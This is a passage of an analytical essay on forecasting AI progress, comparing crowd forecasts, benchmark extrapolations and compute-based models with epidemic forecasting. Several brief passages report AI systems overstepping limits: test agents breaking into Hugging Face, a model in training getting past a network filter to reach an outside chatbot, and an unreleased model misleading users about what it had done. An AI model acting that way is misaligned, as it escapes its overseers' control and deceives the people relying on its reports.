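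The second step can also produce a time horizon. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. A time horizon has no ceiling, so this calculation can give horizons far longer than the tasks used to fit the rule.

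The first step is the weaker one for forecasts of new models. Companies also improve their training methods and data, and those improvements are hard to separate from the effect of computing power using released models alone. METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, suggests how much the relationship can change. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. A forecaster who relied on training compute alone would have expected about half the progress. The cause is still disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

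### Simulating AI that speeds up AI research

METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing part of the research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built its model around this mechanism. The model's inputs are the growth of computing power and research staff, the trend in time horizons, and estimates of how much AI at each level of ability speeds up research. The model calculates how fast AI improves, feeds that improvement back into the speed of research, and repeats. The output is a range of dates by which AI might do all of a company's coding, and later all of its research.

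This method is the closest of the three to the renewal equation, because AI helps produce better AI much as infections produce more infections. But epidemiologists can re-estimate Rt every week from thousands of cases, while AI forecasters have few observations of how strongly AI speeds up research.

A stripped-down version shows why that matters. Let P be the progress made so far, in years of research at the original pace. Every k years' worth of progress doubles the pace:

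$$\frac{dP}{dt} = 2^{P/k}$$

| | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after one year | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Progress after two years | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Progress becomes infinite after | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |

Infinite progress is impossible, and a fuller simulation would include limits such as the supply of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. But even in this simple case, one version reaches its end point in half the time the other takes, although the two differ by only about a tenth after one year. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, so nobody could tell from that year's results which version was right.

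Problems with the measurements also affect the simulation. Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". If real research is much harder for AI than METR's tasks, the simulated speed-up will come too early, however well the simulation models the feedback.

### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. It relies mostly on judgement, although it includes a model. The forecasters used trend lines and simulations to estimate computing power, coding ability and research speed, but they had to choose many of the parameters themselves. They wrote the parts about governments, spies and company decisions from judgement, with help from outside experts and role-playing exercises.

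Some of the scenario's predictions concerned published benchmarks, so others could check them. In a forum thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, one commenter checked the prediction for SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, and the prediction was 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score had reached about 75%, a rise of roughly half the predicted amount. Another commenter compared GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes with the scenario's accelerating curve, which showed four hours at the end of the year. Catching up would have taken more than three doublings in under five months.

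The AI Futures Project's own grading covered more measures and put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later grading raised this to about 75%. At a constant 65%, an event two years away in the scenario would take 37 months, and at 75% it would take 32. But progress accelerates in the scenario, so being somewhat behind in the first year doesn't show how far behind progress will be in the third. People who grade their own forecast also have some freedom in choosing and weighting the measures.

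The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR's results from Anthropic are several months ahead of the scenario. METR's best guess was that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The scenario can therefore be late on benchmark scores and early on the speed of research. It is hard to say which matters more, because the scenario's later events depend on research speed, but benchmarks are easier to verify.

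METR's estimate is the most direct evidence so far on the feedback that these simulations assume. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic's staff believed that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A simulation that used their figure as the overall speed of research would show progress about six times too fast.

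Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, including much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Other forecasters can use the number in their simulations, but they can't check how METR arrived at it.

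## How well crowds have forecast AI capabilities

The record of crowd forecasts of AI benchmark scores goes back only a few years. Early crowds greatly underestimated progress in language models, while a larger crowd came close on most of the benchmarks it forecast for 2025. A few of these forecasts can be compared with a trend extrapolation of the same quantity.

### Steinhardt's forecasts, 2021–23

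In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that Steinhardt's own group had released. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether AI could recognise deliberately distorted images and actions in short videos.

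When forecasting began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The crowd expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the crowd expected 57.1% and the score was about 68%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both results were in the far tails of the crowd's distributions. The crowd had not expected MATH to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly optimistic. Its forecasts were somewhat too low for video and somewhat too high for distorted images.

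The crowd predicted a top score of 12.7% on MATH, but Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the crowd's forecast would have been too high if Google had waited until 1 July.

Hypermind's website may have made the crowd look more overconfident than it was, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026 with a tool that had no such limit. The score reached in June 2022 was already near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

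*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, published in July 2022, gave Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023. MATH reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and MMLU reached 86.4%, the 66th. The Metaculus crowd gave similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low. While the question was still open, Steinhardt pointed out that their MMLU median of 72.5% was below the 74.2% he expected from simply combining two existing methods.

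Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranks the Metaculus crowd and himself about equal, ahead of the AI experts and superforecasters in a separate tournament, with Hypermind last. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he judged its participants' forecasts for 2024 against Metaculus forecasts made a year later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats part of this ranking and calls Metaculus and Steinhardt the best calibrated, but two outcomes are far too few to measure calibration. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contained only 60% of outcomes would still capture both outcomes 36% of the time.

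Steinhardt's forecasts are unusual because he published his reasoning, whereas the German and Polish epidemic study did not record its forecasters' reasoning. For MATH, he listed possible improvements and estimated how much each would add, which is close to building a small causal model by hand. He expected larger models to add about six percentage points, for example, and found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine. Most of the improvements he listed happened. But he forgot that larger models usually also train on more data, and that the next model to set the record might have had less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva. His total was roughly correct, partly because his errors offset each other.

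### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts, made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, then tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group assigned to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

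| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely outcome doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, since events with a 9.3% probability should happen about one time in 11. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how closely the outcomes were linked. If the outcomes were independent, all four would happen about once in 32,000 times under the superforecasters' probabilities and about once in 500 under the experts'.

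The outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised the scores on all four. At the other extreme, a single cause could have decided all of them. The chance of seeing all four could then be as high as the lowest probability each group gave to any one of them, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. An 8.6% chance is not remarkably small, so the experts may just have been unlucky. The four results favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65 if the outcomes were independent, and by less than four if they were completely linked.

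The Olympiad result also overstates how badly people forecast AI in general. The question asked which year AI would win gold, so it could resolve early only if AI progressed quickly. Similar questions where progress has been slow are still open, so they can't yet be counted as successes for the people who expected slow progress. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they don't have this bias.

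The experts may have done better on AI because specialists expect their own field to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI, rather than because they understood it. On climate technology, experts also expected more progress than superforecasters, and there it made them less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

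The superforecasters did respond to news. In the tournament's first stage, the 95th percentile of their MATH forecast for 2024 was only 55%, because they had not accounted for Minerva's result. They raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage, and one participant cited the failure of the Hypermind forecasts as a warning. Arguments about long-run dangers had much less effect. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side's views.

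The Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

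This is the broadest comparison of human forecasts with extrapolation in the AI forecasting record, but it provides little evidence about AI. The 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. According to the Institute, the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. By contrast, a forecast of no change in scores on the MATH benchmark would have been badly wrong.

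The participants also forecast spending on AI training, for which Epoch AI had its own estimates. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* puts the superforecasters' expected growth at 6.4% to 11% a year and the experts' at 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Spending would take more than six years to double at 11% a year, but less than two and a half at 34%. The comparison doesn't include actual spending, but the gap is too wide for both the participants and Epoch to have been close.

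### The survey of forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the survey's organisers. The 421 respondents, recruited through X and a newsletter, mostly followed AI closely. Nearly three quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

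RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 1 matches human experts. Cybench uses problems from professional hacking contests, OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. The last column of the table shows how much of the actual gain the median forecast predicted, measured from the scores first shown to respondents.

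| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain as share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |

This crowd was much more accurate than Hypermind's had been when forecasting about as far ahead. Its members had seen several years of rapid progress, whereas in 2021 researchers had tried very few models on MATH. They also chose to answer a survey about AI, while Hypermind's forecasters were generalists. Either difference could explain the better forecasts.

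The near-perfect median on FrontierMath is partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. A different mix of early and late respondents would have moved the combined median away from the outcome. Epoch later corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so the crowd had predicted the score on a partly faulty test.

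The SWE-bench forecast looks worse after accounting for the o3 announcement, which raised the starting score to 71.7%. The median forecast of 88% implied a gain of about 16 points from there, but the actual gain was nine. Many respondents argued that companies were optimising their models for this benchmark and that scores usually rise quickly in the middle of an S-shaped curve.

Epoch's reviewer agreed with these arguments and was puzzled that scores had stopped near 80%. He doubted that faulty problems explained this, since other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, which would limit a model that had never seen the problems to roughly 84%. Part of the crowd's overestimate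 may therefore have come from faulty tests.

On Cybench, the few dozen people who explained their forecasts gave two main reasons for expecting slower progress. Some thought the tasks were hard and did not extend the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This second reason, a judgement about company behaviour that a fitted curve would not include, made the forecasts worse in this case.

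The other two outcomes were less certain than they appear in the table. Epoch described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when it believed the outcome was 66.3%. It later changed the figure to 72.6%, which doubled the error to almost 13 points. OSWorld's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and an untested leading model might have scored higher.

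Respondents could also give 80% intervals. Between 70% and 87% of these contained the outcome, depending on the benchmark. The average was 81%, close to the 80% expected from good calibration. However, the epidemic studies measured how often one crowd's intervals contained many outcomes, whereas here many people forecast the same five outcomes, which all depended on the same few AI models. If progress had been much faster or slower that year, most of their intervals could have missed. Only about 40% of the people who answered the benchmark questions gave usable intervals, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

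The crowd did worse on questions other than benchmarks. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, while actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

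The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk ratings. OpenAI raised them for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), model autonomy (65%), and chemical, biological and nuclear risks (30%). These medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Many respondents gave the last category a low probability because they doubted that AI could devise a truly new threat, but OpenAI's definition also covered substantially helping people with only basic training.

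### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers AI's progress in AI research, among other topics, and one question used the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

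The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel later forecast METR's time horizon. The panel's forecast of the 80% horizon for the end of 2026 has not resolved, and its score will depend partly on which curve METR fits to its results.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third of 421 in the 2025 survey, made her predictions for 2026 in mid-January. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, her forecast of the 50% horizon for software tasks seemed "clearly too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Cotra also thought that AI had disproved her prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but she found the case more ambiguous when she checked.

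Sometimes a benchmark changes so much that a forecast can't be scored. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September 2026?* attracted 143 forecasters, but Metaculus annulled the part about the hardest tier of FrontierMath, probably because Epoch had replaced the problem set in June.

### People and extrapolation on the same benchmarks

Three of the benchmarks in the 2025 survey also have a published extrapolation for almost the same date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench for January 2026. It was published in February 2025, shortly after most people had answered the survey.

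Their method has the same two steps as the index-based forecasts described earlier, but it starts from release dates instead of computing power and uses Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena instead of an index. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Leading models' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line over time.

Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on earlier results from 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting newer ones. The two-step method they chose had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Another two-step method, which used a general score calculated from many benchmarks, was slightly more accurate, but those benchmark results weren't available for every leading model. Both two-step methods gave better forecasts with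 release dates than with training compute. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate the methods would be a year ahead.

The researchers made two forecasts each for SWE-bench and Cybench. The lower one assumes a simple agent without special tools or extra computing time, and the higher one uses the best publicly reported results. The survey also counted the best public results, so the higher forecast is the fair one to compare with it. For RE-Bench, the researchers made only the lower forecast.

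| Benchmark | Crowd's median | Extrapolation | Outcome | Crowd's error | Extrapolation's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | 7 points too high | 6 points too high |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% | 20 points too low | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 0.40 too low |

The extrapolation was slightly closer on two benchmarks, and the crowd was much closer on the third. This is very little evidence about which method forecasts better. With three benchmarks, one method has to be closer on at least two, and the one-point difference on SWE-bench is smaller than the uncertainty about how many of its problems work. Pimpale and colleagues also give the higher SWE-bench forecast as 85% elsewhere in their paper, and using that figure would change the difference by more than one point. The three scores also came from the same generation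 of AI models in the same year, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

The RE-Bench result is the most interesting but the least fair, because the extrapolation relied on METR's scores for eight models, and METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of them. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low for this reason, and because they did not allow for models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their answers by using more computing time. Many survey respondents expected these models to do well on this kind of task. Their use of news that the extrapolation lacked could explain the result, but so could the difference in test conditions, and one benchmark is not enough to tell which.

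The extrapolation's central estimate was that AI would match the human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI passed that score by the end of 2025, near the early end of the interval. Because the interval spans almost eight years, a result inside it is only weak evidence that the extrapolation was accurate.

The crowd and extrapolation also erred in the same direction on all three benchmarks. Averaging their forecasts would have given 87.5% on SWE-bench and 64% on Cybench, neither more accurate than the better of the two forecasts. The crowd may not have been independent of extrapolation, since many respondents said they had assumed earlier rates of improvement would continue.

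A second comparison comes from ForecastBench. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute linearly extrapolated language models' past improvement and estimated that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026 (95% interval: December 2025 to January 2028). The LEAP panel then forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. According to Good Judgment, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

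The Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, four months before the extrapolation's central date and well over a year before the earliest of the panel's medians. The superforecasters were the closest of the three groups, although on the AI benchmarks of 2022 they had been further off than the experts. But parity isn't a win, so the panel's milestone may not have been reached, and even if it has, this is again only one outcome.

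A better test would be easy to set up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The organisers could also enter a trend extrapolation, with its formula and data fixed before the forecasting deadline. After a few dozen questions over several years, they could compare people with extrapolation without having to match up forecasts afterwards.

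## Which parts of the epidemic evidence carry over to AI

Without such tournaments, the case for trusting crowds on AI depends heavily on the epidemic studies. Put simply, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In epidemics, crowds did well when news about coming changes mattered.
2. AI progress over the next few months also depends on such news.
3. Forecasters can get the news in time to use it.
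4. A crowd should therefore beat a trend extrapolation of AI progress over short periods.

The claim about epidemics is plausible but unproven. Nobody recorded the participants' reasoning, and news may have made the UK forecasts worse. The claims about AI are easier to check, because in the second half of 2026 OpenAI interrupted its training twice and withheld a model it had planned to release.

### Pauses in training

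In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

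The second pause came after a model in training got past a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

The pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all progress at the company, and its time horizon had otherwise doubled every 89 days, the horizon would have ended up about 18% lower than it would have without the pauses. A drop of this size would be hard to see in the data, since METR's software correction in March changed recent results by up to 20%. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 25 lost days amount to about one point.

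Restrictions affect an epidemic much more than a pause in development affects AI progress. Restrictions lower the epidemic's growth rate, so the error of a forecast that ignores them keeps growing. A pause delays AI progress by the length of the pause, and progress can then continue at the old rate.

A pause at one company also has less effect on a record that any company can break. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the August pause could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release timelines. Anthropic also paused some work after its own incidents, but it had resumed most of that work by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

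The safeguards introduced after the pauses could have a longer effect. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so if the total were fixed, monitoring would take a sixth of it. The company also reported that stricter security had delayed its research. These safeguards could slow progress for months, though a trend line refitted to new results would gradually reflect the slowdown.

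No slowdown is visible so far. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index. This is weak evidence, because a month's interruption would barely change a rate calculated over more than a year. The 16.4 points also can't be compared directly with Epoch's 14, since OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version.

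A forecaster who had not heard about either pause would therefore have lost little accuracy. A pause that lasted six months, or one that every leading company joined, would resemble a lockdown much more closely.

### Withheld releases

A withheld release can affect a forecast more than a short pause can. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch after the model failed safety tests, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The model did not reliably stay within its permissions and was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

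The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. According to OpenAI, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

Suppose forecasters had been asked to predict the best published score on some benchmark by 31 October. Someone who read the news in late September could have lowered her forecast, while a trend line would have continued upwards. But the news was weak evidence of what OpenAI could build. The company had already trained the model, and Origo notes that it may use the same base for later models.

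Other models show the same gap between reaching a capability and publishing it. On 7 August, almost four weeks before GPT-6 Astra's release, MacRumors (2026) reported that the model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Fortune (2026) reported that a different, unreleased model played an important role in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. That model may never appear on a public chart.

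If every model waits g days between reaching a capability and publishing it, the two curves have the same shape:

$$P(t) = R(t-g)$$

Let R(t) be the best capability that any company has reached by time t, and P(t) the best that any company has published, which lags R(t) by the wait between reaching a capability and publishing it. A constant wait doesn't affect the measured doubling time, but a changing one does. Suppose the true doubling time is 89 days and the wait grows from 30 days to 75 over 90 days. The results published in that period then cover only 45 days of progress. The published time horizon grows by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, and a line fitted to the period gives a doubling time of 178 days. If companies later shorten the wait, progress will appear to speed up even if research continues at the same pace.

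Benchmark records also rise in jumps, usually when a company releases a model. Forecasting next month's record therefore partly means forecasting whether a strong model will come out in time. Google, for example, published its MATH result on the day the Hypermind question closed. News about releases could help a crowd with such forecasts, much as news may have helped with COVID-19 cases. A six-week delay matters less in a forecast for a year ahead.

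### Information that outsiders don't have

A government has to announce a lockdown, usually before it takes effect, because people can't follow a rule they haven't heard of. An AI company can stop or restart training without telling anyone. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, an outsider could reasonably have assumed that the pause was continuing.

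The technical data are usually secret too. OpenAI made an exception in November 2026, when it published how accurately its models since GPT-3.5 predict the next piece of a text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, and the newspaper found no equivalent figures from other companies.

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra calls it the first model "externally released" at the company's High level for AI self-improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026, cited earlier as thezvi) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That wording leaves open whether an internal model reached the level first.

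Forecasters also have to convert news into numbers, which is easier when they have seen similar events before. By November 2020, epidemic forecasters had seen what the spring lockdowns did to case counts. When OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. If so, forecasters had no earlier public cases to help them estimate how long the delay would last.

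Secrecy at AI companies keeps the same information out of both crowd forecasts and trend lines, which removes part of the reason for expecting a crowd to do better. A crowd that included company employees would know more, but confidentiality rules would presumably stop the employees from using what they knew.

### Underestimating fast growth

A crowd that knows about coming changes can still lose to a model if it consistently underestimates growth, as the Hypermind forecasters did on MATH and MMLU and the AI Digest survey's respondents did on revenue.

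But forecasts are not always too low. Respondents to the same survey also predicted what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI reports that the median respondent expected 2%, up from about 0.4%, and the outcome was around 0.6%. On a log scale, this overestimate is almost twice as large as the underestimate of revenue. The respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold and concern to grow more than fourfold, so they may simply have been poor at judging which quantity would grow quickly.

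If crowds do tend to underestimate AI progress, whether they forecast better than a trend line depends on how often the trend breaks. As an invented example, suppose a crowd's typical log error is 0.2 in a quiet quarter and 0.3 in a quarter with a major disruption, while a trend line's is 0.1 and 0.6. Their average errors are equal if one quarter in four brings a disruption, and the crowd's is lower if disruptions are more common. Nobody has enough resolved forecasts to replace these numbers with real ones.

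Judgement can also add only so much when a simple model already uses the best information. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets had only 3% less error than a simple model for American football and 6% less for films' box-office takings. The football model used home advantage and the teams' records, and the film model used the number of cinema screens and the volume of internet searches.

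The essay replies that sports leagues deliberately match teams evenly, which leaves little to predict. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.13 in Brier score, compared with about 0.04 for the football markets. AI benchmarks probably leave more room for judgement than football does, because the available extrapolations are rough.

### Which AI outcomes might resemble deaths

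If some AI outcomes follow an earlier indicator, as COVID-19 deaths followed cases, models should have an advantage in forecasting them, and crowds should do relatively better on outcomes without such an indicator. This is only a hypothesis, because this pattern in COVID-19 forecasts did not clearly appear outside Germany and Poland.

| AI outcome | Indicator that moves first | What could break the link | Closer to |
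|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power in six months | Sites under construction | Late equipment or grid connections | Deaths |
| Total revenue for the year | Revenue in the first few months | Price changes, lost customers | Deaths, loosely |
| Annualised revenue at the end of the year | Current growth rate | A new product succeeding or failing | Cases |
| Best published benchmark score | Computing power and training results, mostly secret | New methods, different test conditions, a withheld release | Cases |

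Data-centre power is the clearest parallel to the epidemic case. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, and outsiders can see the construction site, so a model can use projects already under way to calculate much of the power that will be available in six months. Delays vary, but a forecaster can estimate them from earlier projects.

For revenue, the answer depends on whether the forecast is of the annualised figure or the year's total. Annualised revenue, which the AI Digest survey used, is roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve. If the three companies in the survey grew steadily during 2025, their total revenue for the year was about $15 billion, half the year-end annualised figure. Someone who expected 2.5-fold growth would have been 47% too low on the year-end annualised figure but only 32% too low on the total, because the total includes the early months, before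 the error had built up.

That total is close to the crowd's median forecast of $16 billion for the annualised figure, so people might have misread the question. Epoch AI doubts this because, of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, only two were clearly thinking of the full year, while nine mentioned annualised revenue.

The same outcome can also be like deaths for one forecaster and like cases for another, depending on what each has already seen. Reuters reporter Deepa Seetharaman wrote on 1 September that OpenAI's internal tests had already shown GPT-6 Astra to be well ahead of the company's best public model. An employee who had seen those tests could have forecast many of the scores published two days later, while everyone else had to guess them.

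### Whether computing power can serve as the indicator

Forecasting benchmark scores the way a convolution model forecasts deaths would require a stable link between computing power and capability. The figures OpenAI published in November allow a partial check. They include the models' log-perplexity, the measure of text-prediction error that a scaling law describes, where lower values are better. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 40%.

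| Log-perplexity | Model or ability, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Major gains in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives these values. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, stressed that it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which value. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but the company doesn't know what they will be. An epidemiologist in the same position would know that a wave of illness was coming but not how many people it would kill.

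The link also changed over time. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same log-perplexity as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, so he concludes that nearly all the progress came from later stages of training, which log-perplexity doesn't measure. A forecaster who relied on it would have expected hardly any improvement. An outdated fatality ratio caused a similar error in the UK software's death forecasts.

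Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact. Later models divide text into different pieces, and longer pieces are harder to guess, which could have hidden some improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little test data for this measure.

In 2026, log-perplexity began to fall quickly. Pachocki attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI doing some of the research. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. If so, a forecaster can know exactly how much computing power a data centre will have and still misjudge the model trained there.

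Test conditions add another source of error. GPT-6.2 Astra got its higher score on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of its predecessor's cost, so a forecaster would also need to know each test's spending limit. Results also vary by type of work. In OpenAI's internal data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Even an accurate average success rate would be far off for both.

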